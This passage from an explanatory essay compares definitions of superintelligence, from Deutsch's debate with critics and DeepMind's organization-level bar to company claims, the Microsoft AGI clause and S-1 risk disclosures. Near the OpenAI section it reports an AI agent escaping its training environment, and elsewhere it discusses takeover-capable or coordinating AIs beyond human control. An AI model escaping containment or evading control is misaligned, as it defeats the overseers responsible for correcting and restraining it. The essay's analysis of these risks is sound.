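Even if Deutsch is right about what people could think with unlimited time, nobody has unlimited time. He accepts that this matters for some problems. He told Patel that we could not solve many cases of the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. With thirty cities, there are about four million trillion trillion possible routes. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all.

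Mathematicians have found cleverer methods that solve a thirty-city case in under a second, so one good idea helped more than an astronomical increase in speed would have. Deutsch can say that the idea was knowledge, which anyone can now learn, while his critics can say that being able to check every route in principle is useless to a mind that hasn't yet had the idea.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, put the critics' case more formally in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Theorists rank machines by what they can recognize. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether every opening bracket in a text has a closing one, because the text may open more brackets than the machine can count. Yampolskiy grants that people with infinite time would belong in the same class as a superintelligence, but he argues that in practice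 they would be like the machine with a fixed number of states.

Deutsch's remedy is to upgrade people. Harris imagined AIs that think a million times faster than we do, so that a week alone would give them the equivalent of 20,000 years to scheme. Deutsch replied that they would pass through a stage when they were only one year ahead, and that whatever sped them up could speed us up too. Harris then asked what would happen if superhuman AI proved easier to build than brain implants. Deutsch thought this implausible but had no principle that ruled it out, so his remedy depends on a forecast about which technology comes first.

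*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that a radically augmented human would have a different kind of intelligence. A commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* agreed that a future version of himself with extra hardware might understand anything, but doubted that it could explain what it understood to his present self, just as he couldn't explain to his kindergarten self how group theory is used in semiconductor physics. If Deutsch means that people could *become* minds that understand everything, his claim is close to Bostrom's indirect reach, and the two hardly disagree. They do disagree if he means that people could understand everything with the brains they have now, given enough patience and something to write with.

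### Six switches

A toy problem shows why the pencil matters. Suppose a lamp has six switches and lights whenever an odd number of them are on. A group of people try to discover this rule by watching a machine repeatedly set the switches at random. Each person can keep track of at most four switches at once.

There are fifteen ways to pick four switches out of six, so fifteen people can each watch a different set. If the lamp depended on only four switches, one of them would notice, but it depends on all six. When the person watching the first four sees that two are on, the lamp lights only if exactly one of the other two is on, which happens half the time. The lamp also lights half the time for any other setting of the first four. All fifteen people therefore report no pattern, just as they would if the lamp lit at random. Adding a million more people wouldn't help, because they would only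 watch the same sets of four again.

A mind that could take in all six switches might spot the rule quickly, but the group can catch up if it has paper. This illustrates Deutsch's favorite line from Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I". There are only 64 settings, so people can write them all down with the state of the lamp beside each, and somebody who studies the table may think of counting the switches that are on. Instead of holding six switches in mind, anyone can then go along the row remembering one word, "odd" or "even", and changing it at each switch that is on.

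It fits because the table is short and the rule can be made short too. With sixty switches, the full table would have more than a quintillion lines, so the group would have to guess the rule from a tiny part of it. Some rules may also be impossible to shorten. If a rule has no pattern at all, no mind can do better than look up the answers. But there could be rules that a mind able to hold fifty parts at once would understand, and that nobody could break into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind. People could have a computer apply such a rule and check that its answers were correct, without any of them understanding why they were correct.

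Nobody has shown that important parts of science can't be simplified enough for a human to understand. People have simplified many hard ideas, which somewhat supports Deutsch's view. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ideas that nobody managed to simplify would not be in the textbooks.

### What would count as a difference in kind

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on understanding the inner workings of AI models, uses the term "alien concepts" for ideas that help cause a model's behavior but that humans fundamentally can't comprehend. Deutsch says such concepts can't exist. The paper also describes the opposite hypothesis, "strong explanatory optimism", that people could understand such a system if they had enough time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

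One test for a difference in kind is whether people can learn to solve the problems the machine solves. Solving problems people can't isn't enough, since a calculator does that. In the test, people would get the machine's best explanation of its method, years of study, as many colleagues as they like, paper and ordinary computers. They would then try new problems of the same sort without the machine. If they do better as the help increases, the difference is one of degree, even if they never fully catch up. If they do no better than guessing however much help they get, while the machine keeps solving the problems, that is good evidence of a difference in kind. Chimpanzees seem to be in this position with writing. Brain implants would have to be excluded, because they change the mind being tested.

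A flat result would still not be proof, because the machine might be a bad teacher, or people might need an idea that nobody has had yet. Mathematicians worked on cubic equations for well over a thousand years before anyone found a general algebraic solution, which an undergraduate can now learn in an afternoon.

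## The view that superintelligence must outperform whole organizations

It may be hard to find out whether a machine has ideas that no human could ever learn, but people can compare its results with their own. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses such a comparison to define ASI as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task people care about.

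They make this concrete with a comparison group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have about a year to do better. Nvidia, with 43,000 employees, is about the right size, but its staff work on many problems at once.

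This bar is somewhere between the third rung on the ladder of comparisons, smarter than any human at nearly everything, and the fourth, smarter than all humans together. In 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale of progress toward AGI with a similar bar at the top. According to Fortune (2024), the top level was AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, since their ASI has to outperform the organization, not just do its work.

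### Why a group, and why 2010

With software, it is hard to say what counts as one mind. If a company runs a million copies of the same model and they write an encyclopedia together, it isn't clear whether to compare them with one author or with a million. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances. They set a high standard to avoid this question, since one giant mind and a million small ones would have to outperform the same group of people.

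On this view, the human group can recruit from the entire human population and is judged by the best result it could achieve by any means, including letting its best member work alone. In Yudkowsky's examples, a machine would have to beat something like an ideal Boeing at designing airliners and the world champion at Go. A machine that was good only at work that can be divided among many workers wouldn't qualify.

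The definition limits the human group to the technology of 2010 because what people can do depends on their tools. If the standard were whatever humans can do, it would rise every time someone wrote a better textbook or built a faster computer. It might become impossible to meet, because people could always build their own ASI to do the task, which a group with ten years and only 2010 technology couldn't do.

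With a fixed date, however, meeting the standard would mean less as time went on. Today's weather forecasters have satellites and computers, so they would easily beat tens of thousands of the best forecasters of 1910. People with the tools of 2060 might likewise beat the experts of 2010 at virtually everything.

Genewein's bar also specifies which tools the people may use, but not which tools the machine may use. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A model that failed Genewein's bar one year could pass it the next because someone had given it better tools.

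Nor can the demand for speed apply to every task. Genewein and colleagues accept, as Amodei does, that some experiments can't be hurried.

They also considered a stricter test, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would pass if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. Chess shows that a system can outperform people without making them obsolete. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person and a program working together could still beat a program alone.

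Genewein and colleagues set this test aside partly because it could be much harder to pass if people with AI tools can keep contributing to systems far above their own level. They also thought it encouraged a mistake, since someone would still have to put the system to work on things that people find useful and worthwhile, even if people had no more thinking to add.

### A score for every possible task

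To say that one system is more intelligent than another across virtually all tasks, we need a way to add up their results on those tasks. Genewein and colleagues take their method from the Legg-Hutter score, which two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, introduced in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that most concern "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

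An agent is anything that takes in information and acts. An environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a game, a puzzle or a job, and it sends back observations and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best strategy with fair coins is to always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player would notice after a while and change the guess.

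The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
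- Σ means adding up weight times reward for every environment, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

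Here is a toy version with three environments and two agents: a learner that picks up simple patterns and a program that only plays chess. The complexities are invented, and real ones would be far larger.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press whichever button is lit | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Press two buttons in turn | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
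| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. The chess program scores 1/64, or about 0.016, although it plays chess perfectly. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expected a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion.

The toy version also shows that any single hard task counts for very little, which is a weakness because hard tasks are where people would most expect a superintelligence to stand out. If the learner became perfect at chess as well, its score would rise only from 0.3 to about 0.316. Hard tasks count for more together because there are so many of them, but most are of no interest to anyone. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects basing the weights on a preference for simplicity. Genewein and colleagues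 suggest that anyone who finds the full set of tasks too broad could restrict it to those of present and future human interest, though someone would then have to decide which tasks those are.

Nobody can calculate the real score, because confirming that a program is the shortest one that works means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the score "only asymptotically computable", meaning roughly that a computer can keep getting closer to it but never finish. They add that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter defend separating a definition from a test by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence exactly even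 though no set of tests can prove that a given sequence is random.

The score gives Genewein and colleagues a continuous scale with a known maximum. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but machines could in principle keep getting closer to it. This supports the idea that intelligence can go on increasing past the human level.

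Legg and Hutter's score doesn't show where the human level is. They weren't sure that a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They set how intelligent an ASI has to be mostly by comparing it with the imaginary experts of 2010.

### Beating one person or beating everyone

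*Position* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, sets out an older Google DeepMind scale, Levels of AGI. It compares a system with individual adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing English means adults who are literate and fluent in it. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of this group, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A system that is superhuman at a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills, is an ASI.

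An ASI in this sense could be slightly better at designing airliners than any one engineer and still be much worse at it than Boeing. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so even people who work together use "ASI" for systems of very different ability.

Individuals do have the practical advantage that researchers can recruit them. Burnell, Legg, Dafoe and colleagues propose testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They caution that this would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

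Some people who write about the dangers of AI have proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole, which is well above Genewein's threshold. They wanted a separate term because others had begun to call AI superintelligent for being very good at a few tasks, such as coding. An overwhelming superintelligence could outplan all of us, so even a small mismatch between its goals and ours could be disastrous. They made the term clumsy on purpose so that people would be less likely to borrow it and weaken its meaning.

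Some who resist the proposal see no reason to give up the plain word "superintelligence", which Bostrom had already reserved for minds that *greatly* exceed ours. A more substantial objection is that "overwhelming" describes the result of a contest rather than the mind itself, and that result also depends on humanity's defenses and how well people work together. An AI much less intelligent than humanity as a whole might beat a divided and unprepared humanity, so "takeover-capable AI" might be a better name for the danger. It also matters whether an AI is already beyond anyone's control, or is controllable but could build an uncontrollable one if it got enough computers. In the second case, there is still time to keep the computers away from it.

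Counting minds is a problem here too, because a large number of moderately superintelligent AIs, each harmless alone, might be dangerous if they coordinated. A cautious test would therefore compare all the AIs that can act together with all the people who can. Genewein and colleagues also avoid relying on a count of separate AIs, though they were looking for a workable definition, not a warning sign.

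### What could clear the bar

Genewein's standard answers the objection about rich patrons, such as Philip of Macedon, who could hire Aristotle. A superintelligence must outperform the best team of experts that anyone could recruit from all of humanity, so a patron's hired team could at most equal that team, unless it had better tools. The standard also makes the definition absolute.

The experts in this definition are hypothetical. Nobody is going to assemble 30,000 of them, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years, and the experts couldn't forget what they have learned since then. Genewein and colleagues accept that tests based on their definition would be completely impractical. They add that people might not recognize an ASI even if they had access to one, particularly if they gave it only mundane tasks.

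It is also unclear how much better a "well-coordinated" group would do than real organizations, which waste a lot of effort. Past projects such as sequencing the human genome give some idea of what large groups can achieve, but an AI trained on the results would have an unfair advantage in repeating them. Two people could agree about everything a machine had done and still disagree about whether the imaginary experts would have beaten it.

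This standard doesn't specify how a system must get its results, so a large group of ordinary AIs working together might meet it. Genewein and colleagues list coordination among many AGIs as one of four routes to ASI, along with more computing power and data, new methods, and AI that improves AI. They ask what would happen if individual AIs never got far past human level but computing power kept growing. They cite a rough estimate that the number of AIs could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand AIs would become over fifteen million in three years.

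These AIs could form automated companies or trade with each other in markets. They would have advantages over human staff, since copies of one model can quickly share everything they learn. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues would count such a group as an ASI if it outperformed whole organizations, even if none of its members was a genius. In Bostrom's terms, it could have collective superintelligence without quality superintelligence. Someone who reserves the word "superintelligence" for a mind beyond any human's wouldn't apply it to this group, but that part of the disagreement is only about the word.

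Whether a swarm like this would outperform whole organizations is an empirical question. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system about as capable as the median human, so a swarm of AGIs might still fall short, just as a million average Go players wouldn't beat the world champion. Amodei's country of geniuses would have a much better chance. Copies of one model may also lack the variety that makes human specialists useful to each other, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such a group would gain from working together.

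Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't invent fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could have arrived at general relativity. This test seems too harsh as a comparison with human groups, because people took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, and the groups in the comparison have only ten years. They suggest that a large enough group of AIs might become an ASI even if no member could invent a fundamentally new concept. But human experts sometimes find a new concept within ten years, and a group of AIs that never did would lose to them on any problem that required one.

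A swarm of human-level AIs would therefore count as superintelligent only if nearly all the tasks people care about can be divided into parts or done by working faster, using concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues think the main question is which tasks groups can handle, and leave it to future research.

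## How AI companies define and sell superintelligence

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all say they are building superintelligence, and a smaller company is named Safe Superintelligence. None of them has adopted a threshold as exact as Google DeepMind's, which is tens of thousands of experts. They usually describe what superintelligence will do for people, and often don't say how capable it must be.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building superintelligence. That November, Suleyman (2025) announced Microsoft's version in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the company's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. The Decoder and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on OpenAI's two latest statements.

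| Date | Company | What superintelligence is |
|---|---|---|
| May and July 2023 | OpenAI | Future AI far more capable than AGI |
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | The company's one goal and one product, with no definition |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Something humanity is "close to building", according to Altman |
| July 2025 | Meta | "Personal" superintelligence, which helps people pursue their own goals |
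| November 2025 | Microsoft | AI that goes "far beyond" human performance, though Suleyman wants a "humanist" kind that mostly keeps to particular fields |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them |
| April 2026 | Microsoft | Models that deliver product value to enterprises |
| August 2026 | Meta | "Superintelligence beyond human capacity", which everyone can direct |
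| November 2026 | OpenAI | A matter of degree, which AI companies should agree to limit in steps |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's early posts on superintelligence were mostly warnings. In May 2023 Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested an international body to inspect superintelligence projects, like the one for nuclear energy. That July, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI said in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and explained in a footnote that it had chosen the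 word over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the company now knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, and was starting to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He seems to have meant the strong, older sense, though he didn't say what that was. He was probably not giving the word a new meaning, although "true" might suggest one of Stevenson's persuasive definitions.

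By mid-2025, Altman was using the word "superintelligence" mainly to talk about future benefits. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He also wrote that ChatGPT was in some big sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it. That is a claim about reach rather than intelligence, since hundreds of millions of people also rely on an electricity grid, which isn't intelligent.

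OpenAI's most specific definition of superintelligence comes from a policy paper published in April 2026 and presented on its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reported that the paper defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans, even when those humans use AI. To prepare for it, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a four-day working week and higher capital gains taxes for top earners.

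Other reporters used different thresholds. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, left out the assistance, which puts superintelligence on the third rung of the ladder, smarter than any human at nearly everything. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* describes it as outperforming "the collective brilliance of humanity", which is the fourth rung.

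It makes a big difference which AI people may use. If they may use the same AI they are competing against, they can match it by copying its answers. The AI could beat them only if they slowed it down or made its work worse. This test is close to the "human obsolescence" test that the Google DeepMind researchers set aside. If people may use only an older AI, the test is easier for the AI to pass, but somebody has to say which older AI, because a lawyer with a chatbot from 2023 is easier to beat than a lawyer with this year's.

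On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the dangers, writing that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, as Constantin reported. They wanted AI companies to agree on how far the technology may surpass people, and to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure, and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

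This treats superintelligence as something a company can have more or less of, whereas the April definition set a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. A sliding scale suits a policy of stopping at intervals to check. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, so a company could support the proposal without knowing what it would have to give up.

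The change may be partly a response to an incident during training. OpenAI says it paused training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. It says the pause hurt its competitive position.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said superintelligence was within reach but didn't define it. They also said that a safe superintelligence would be their only product and that they wouldn't let management or product cycles distract them. By September they had raised a billion dollars.

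In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had in mind something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a very eager student who doesn't yet know much but can learn any job. Copies could learn different jobs, he said, and then pool what they had learned.

On its first day, such a system would meet almost none of this field's definitions of superintelligence. It couldn't design an airliner or treat malaria, and the experts of 2010 would beat it at practically everything. It would be superintelligent only in how well it learned, though it might meet the other definitions later. Sutskever had also become more sympathetic to releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like, which makes sense if it has to learn on the job.

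### Meta

In June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and told employees that superintelligence was coming into sight. Meta had just paid over $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the division. It was also reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million.

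A month later Zuckerberg added the word "personal." Madhyamam's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI ‘personal superintelligence’* quotes his promise to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" and let people direct it toward what they value in their own lives. He contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. "Personal" describes who controls the machine, not how intelligent it is, so it suits a company whose customers are mostly individuals.

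In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" for systems of very different ability. They include an assistant that teaches languages and hobbies, a lawyer, a "cybersecurity superintelligence" that could break into almost any system, and his own agent, which monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. These are at most on the second rung, smarter than any human at one thing, and planning recipes may not reach that level. He also fears a "singular superintelligence" that could overpower everyone else, which would be on the fourth rung.

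Zuckerberg's central argument is about the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better counsel.

Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI to billions of people. People will be able to buy more computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which Mark Zuckerberg says will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses people collectively value most.

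These two ideas don't fit together well, because auctions favor whoever will pay most. Suppose a tenant uses the free lawyer to sue a landlord over a $2,000 deposit. The landlord owns a thousand apartments and is afraid of setting a precedent, so he buys a hundred times as much computing power. Both sides have a superintelligent lawyer, but they may not be equally matched. Zuckerberg expects the people who defend computer systems to stay ahead of attackers partly because they will have more computing power, and so get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". The landlord's extra computing power should give him the same advantage over the tenant.

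The tenant might still be better off than now, since many tenants have no lawyer. Extra computing power may also stop helping past some point, because a simple case offers only so many good arguments. So the plan could make the courts fairer, though still not fair, and how much fairer depends on how soon extra computing power stops helping.

Zuckerberg sees a bigger problem with AI that improves itself. Such a system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. A laboratory with 1 percent of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective computing power than the rest of the world combined. He argues that Meta and like-minded companies must build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. That might work if several laboratories improved at the same pace, but if one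 made such a gain well before the others, giving everyone else a personal agent wouldn't restore the balance.

Critics mostly attacked Zuckerberg's motives and his confidence. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause on advanced AI, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that openly available models are important, but said that if everyone used Meta's, only Meta would benefit.

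404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* says the future Zuckerberg describes is good primarily for Meta. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* finds that the letter uses "balance of power" 23 times but never mentions "advertising", which brings Meta over $59 billion a quarter. This is a fair point about what Zuckerberg chose to leave out, but it doesn't show that he is wrong to warn about concentrated power, which would be dangerous no matter who profited from the warning.

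### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, starts with a conventional definition, which he later departs from. He writes that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond that. Such a system would probably keep improving, and he says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain it.

He therefore proposes building "humanist superintelligence" instead, which would focus on particular problems, have limited autonomy and always serve people. His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of famously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors managed about 20 percent at best and ordered more expensive tests.

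The result is impressive, but the doctors in the study had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI. They would probably have done better with the help doctors normally have, some of which OpenAI's April definition would have allowed. In any case, a system that only diagnoses diseases is on the second rung with the chess programs.

"Humanist superintelligence" has some features of a persuasive definition, since it keeps an exciting noun and attaches it to a safer machine. Suleyman also makes safety part of the description by calling it an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", though no description can guarantee that. But he openly says what superintelligence normally means, explains why it worries him, and uses a different name for what he wants, so an attentive reader won't confuse the two.

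His later account is harder to defend. By April 2026, Suleyman was explaining superintelligence in terms of the product value Microsoft's models could deliver to enterprises. But spreadsheets deliver a great deal of value without being superintelligent, and a machine that surpassed every human but stayed in a laboratory would deliver none. Value to customers is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is superintelligent in the sense others use, or in the sense Suleyman himself used five months earlier, though it is a sensible goal for a software company.

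### The AGI clause

For years OpenAI had a financial reason to be careful with the word "AGI". Its agreement with Microsoft attached legal consequences to it, which changed several times:

- **2019.** Microsoft invested a billion dollars and received rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. By making that decision, the board could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology.
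- **2023.** The two companies agreed on a financial test, as the news site The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 either way, and it became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.
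- **April 2026.** OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its rights through 2032, but they were no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describes the AGI clause as gone.

The profit test looks absurd as a definition of intelligence. Apple makes about $100 billion a year by selling phones and services, while a brilliant AI that OpenAI gave away would never qualify. The test makes more sense in a contract, because accountants can estimate profits but nobody can audit "most economically valuable work". The expert panel could have considered the right question, but its members might never have agreed on an answer. The companies eventually stopped making payments depend on the word, which is consistent with Chalmers's test.

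Some observers think this clause pushed firms from "AGI" to "superintelligence", and there is some evidence for it. Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* included a footnote saying that his use of "AGI" was not meant to alter or interpret the definitions in the Microsoft agreement. He called the footnote silly but evidently thought he needed it, and using "superintelligence" required no such disclaimer. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team nine days after the October 2025 agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself.

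The new agreement explains why Microsoft could start the team Suleyman announced in November, but not why it called it a superintelligence team, because by then it was just as free to announce an AGI team. OpenAI had also been writing about superintelligence since 2023, and had given a different reason for choosing the word. Meta and Safe Superintelligence used the word too, though neither had such an agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI kept using it after the clause was gone, but this is weaker evidence, since people often keep a habit after they lose the reason for it.

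So the clause probably made OpenAI more cautious about saying "AGI", but it can't explain why the whole industry changed terms. A likelier reason is that "AGI" had stopped sounding ambitious, which made it hard to recruit people to work toward it. Altman said in January 2025 that he knew how to build AGI, and by March 2026 Huang was saying that it had arrived.

### Is a vague goal a bad one?

One defense the companies could offer is that a goal can be useful without being exact. Sutskever's company had no product and no definition of superintelligence, but researchers who joined it knew they would not be working on advertising or office software. A precise target might even do harm if people worked toward passing a test instead of achieving what it was supposed to measure.

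The other defense is that words change meaning as technology changes. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. OpenAI's April 2026 definition fits this defense quite well. By 2026 many experts did their jobs with AI, so people would have learned little from comparing a new system with experts who had none. But physicists changed their minds about atoms because of what they found, and no discovery between November 2025 and April 2026 showed that superintelligence is about product value.

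Executives have made some of the sharpest criticisms of this language, although they usually criticize the term "AGI". Amodei said in January 2025 that he had always thought of it as a marketing term. A month later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described companies announcing that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In August, Altman said "AGI" was not a very useful term.

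Both OpenAI in 2023 and Suleyman in 2025 explained "superintelligence" as something far beyond AGI, so these complaints seem to apply to it too, but only in part. A machine could be so capable that everyone would call it superintelligent, just as everyone calls Everest a mountain even though nobody can say exactly where hills end and mountains begin. The vagueness matters for systems near the border, which companies will be selling first.

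Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2024 that Altman keeps people's attention on an imagined future so that they judge his company by that future instead of by what its products do now. The same criticism would apply to any company that raises money by promising superintelligence. The problem is smaller when the products are good, and they have improved greatly since Karpf wrote. But customers and investors still can't check whether a company has kept its promise if they don't know what would count as superintelligence.

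Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's predictions, tried to make such a promise checkable in 2022 by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. He listed tests that would decide the bet, such as working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but Musk didn't take it. The tests are debatable, since many intelligent people can't cook, but both sides would have known who had won. Few company statements since 2023 are specific enough to settle a bet about superintelligence.

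### What investors read

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe its risks in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. It therefore has a reason to write more plainly there than in an essay.

Anthropic submitted its S-1 filing in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

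In the passages Ortutay quotes, Anthropic describes its systems by what they might do rather than how intelligent they are. It warns that as the systems gain autonomy and people oversee them less, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". An investor can understand that warning without a view on what superintelligence means, and it also applies to systems well below Bostrom's standard.

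In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, because Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is much the same process that Good called an intelligence explosion, presented to investors as a way to stay competitive.

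OpenAI's preliminary filing was confidential when the company announced it in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so investors could not yet compare its wording with Altman's essays. Meta has had public shareholders since 2012. In its earnings statement of July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg told them that he was excited to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". He published his letter on the subject the same day. Accounting rules define the revenue and profit reported in that statement, but no such rule defines "superintelligence".

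## How governments and lawmakers define superintelligence

Federal law doesn't define superintelligence either, but President Donald Trump has given the word an official meaning inside the US government. His executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In this sense, even an email spam filter is super intelligence. Other people in American politics want to ban superintelligence, by which they mean a machine that no human could match, and they now have to distinguish that meaning from the official one.

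### The executive order

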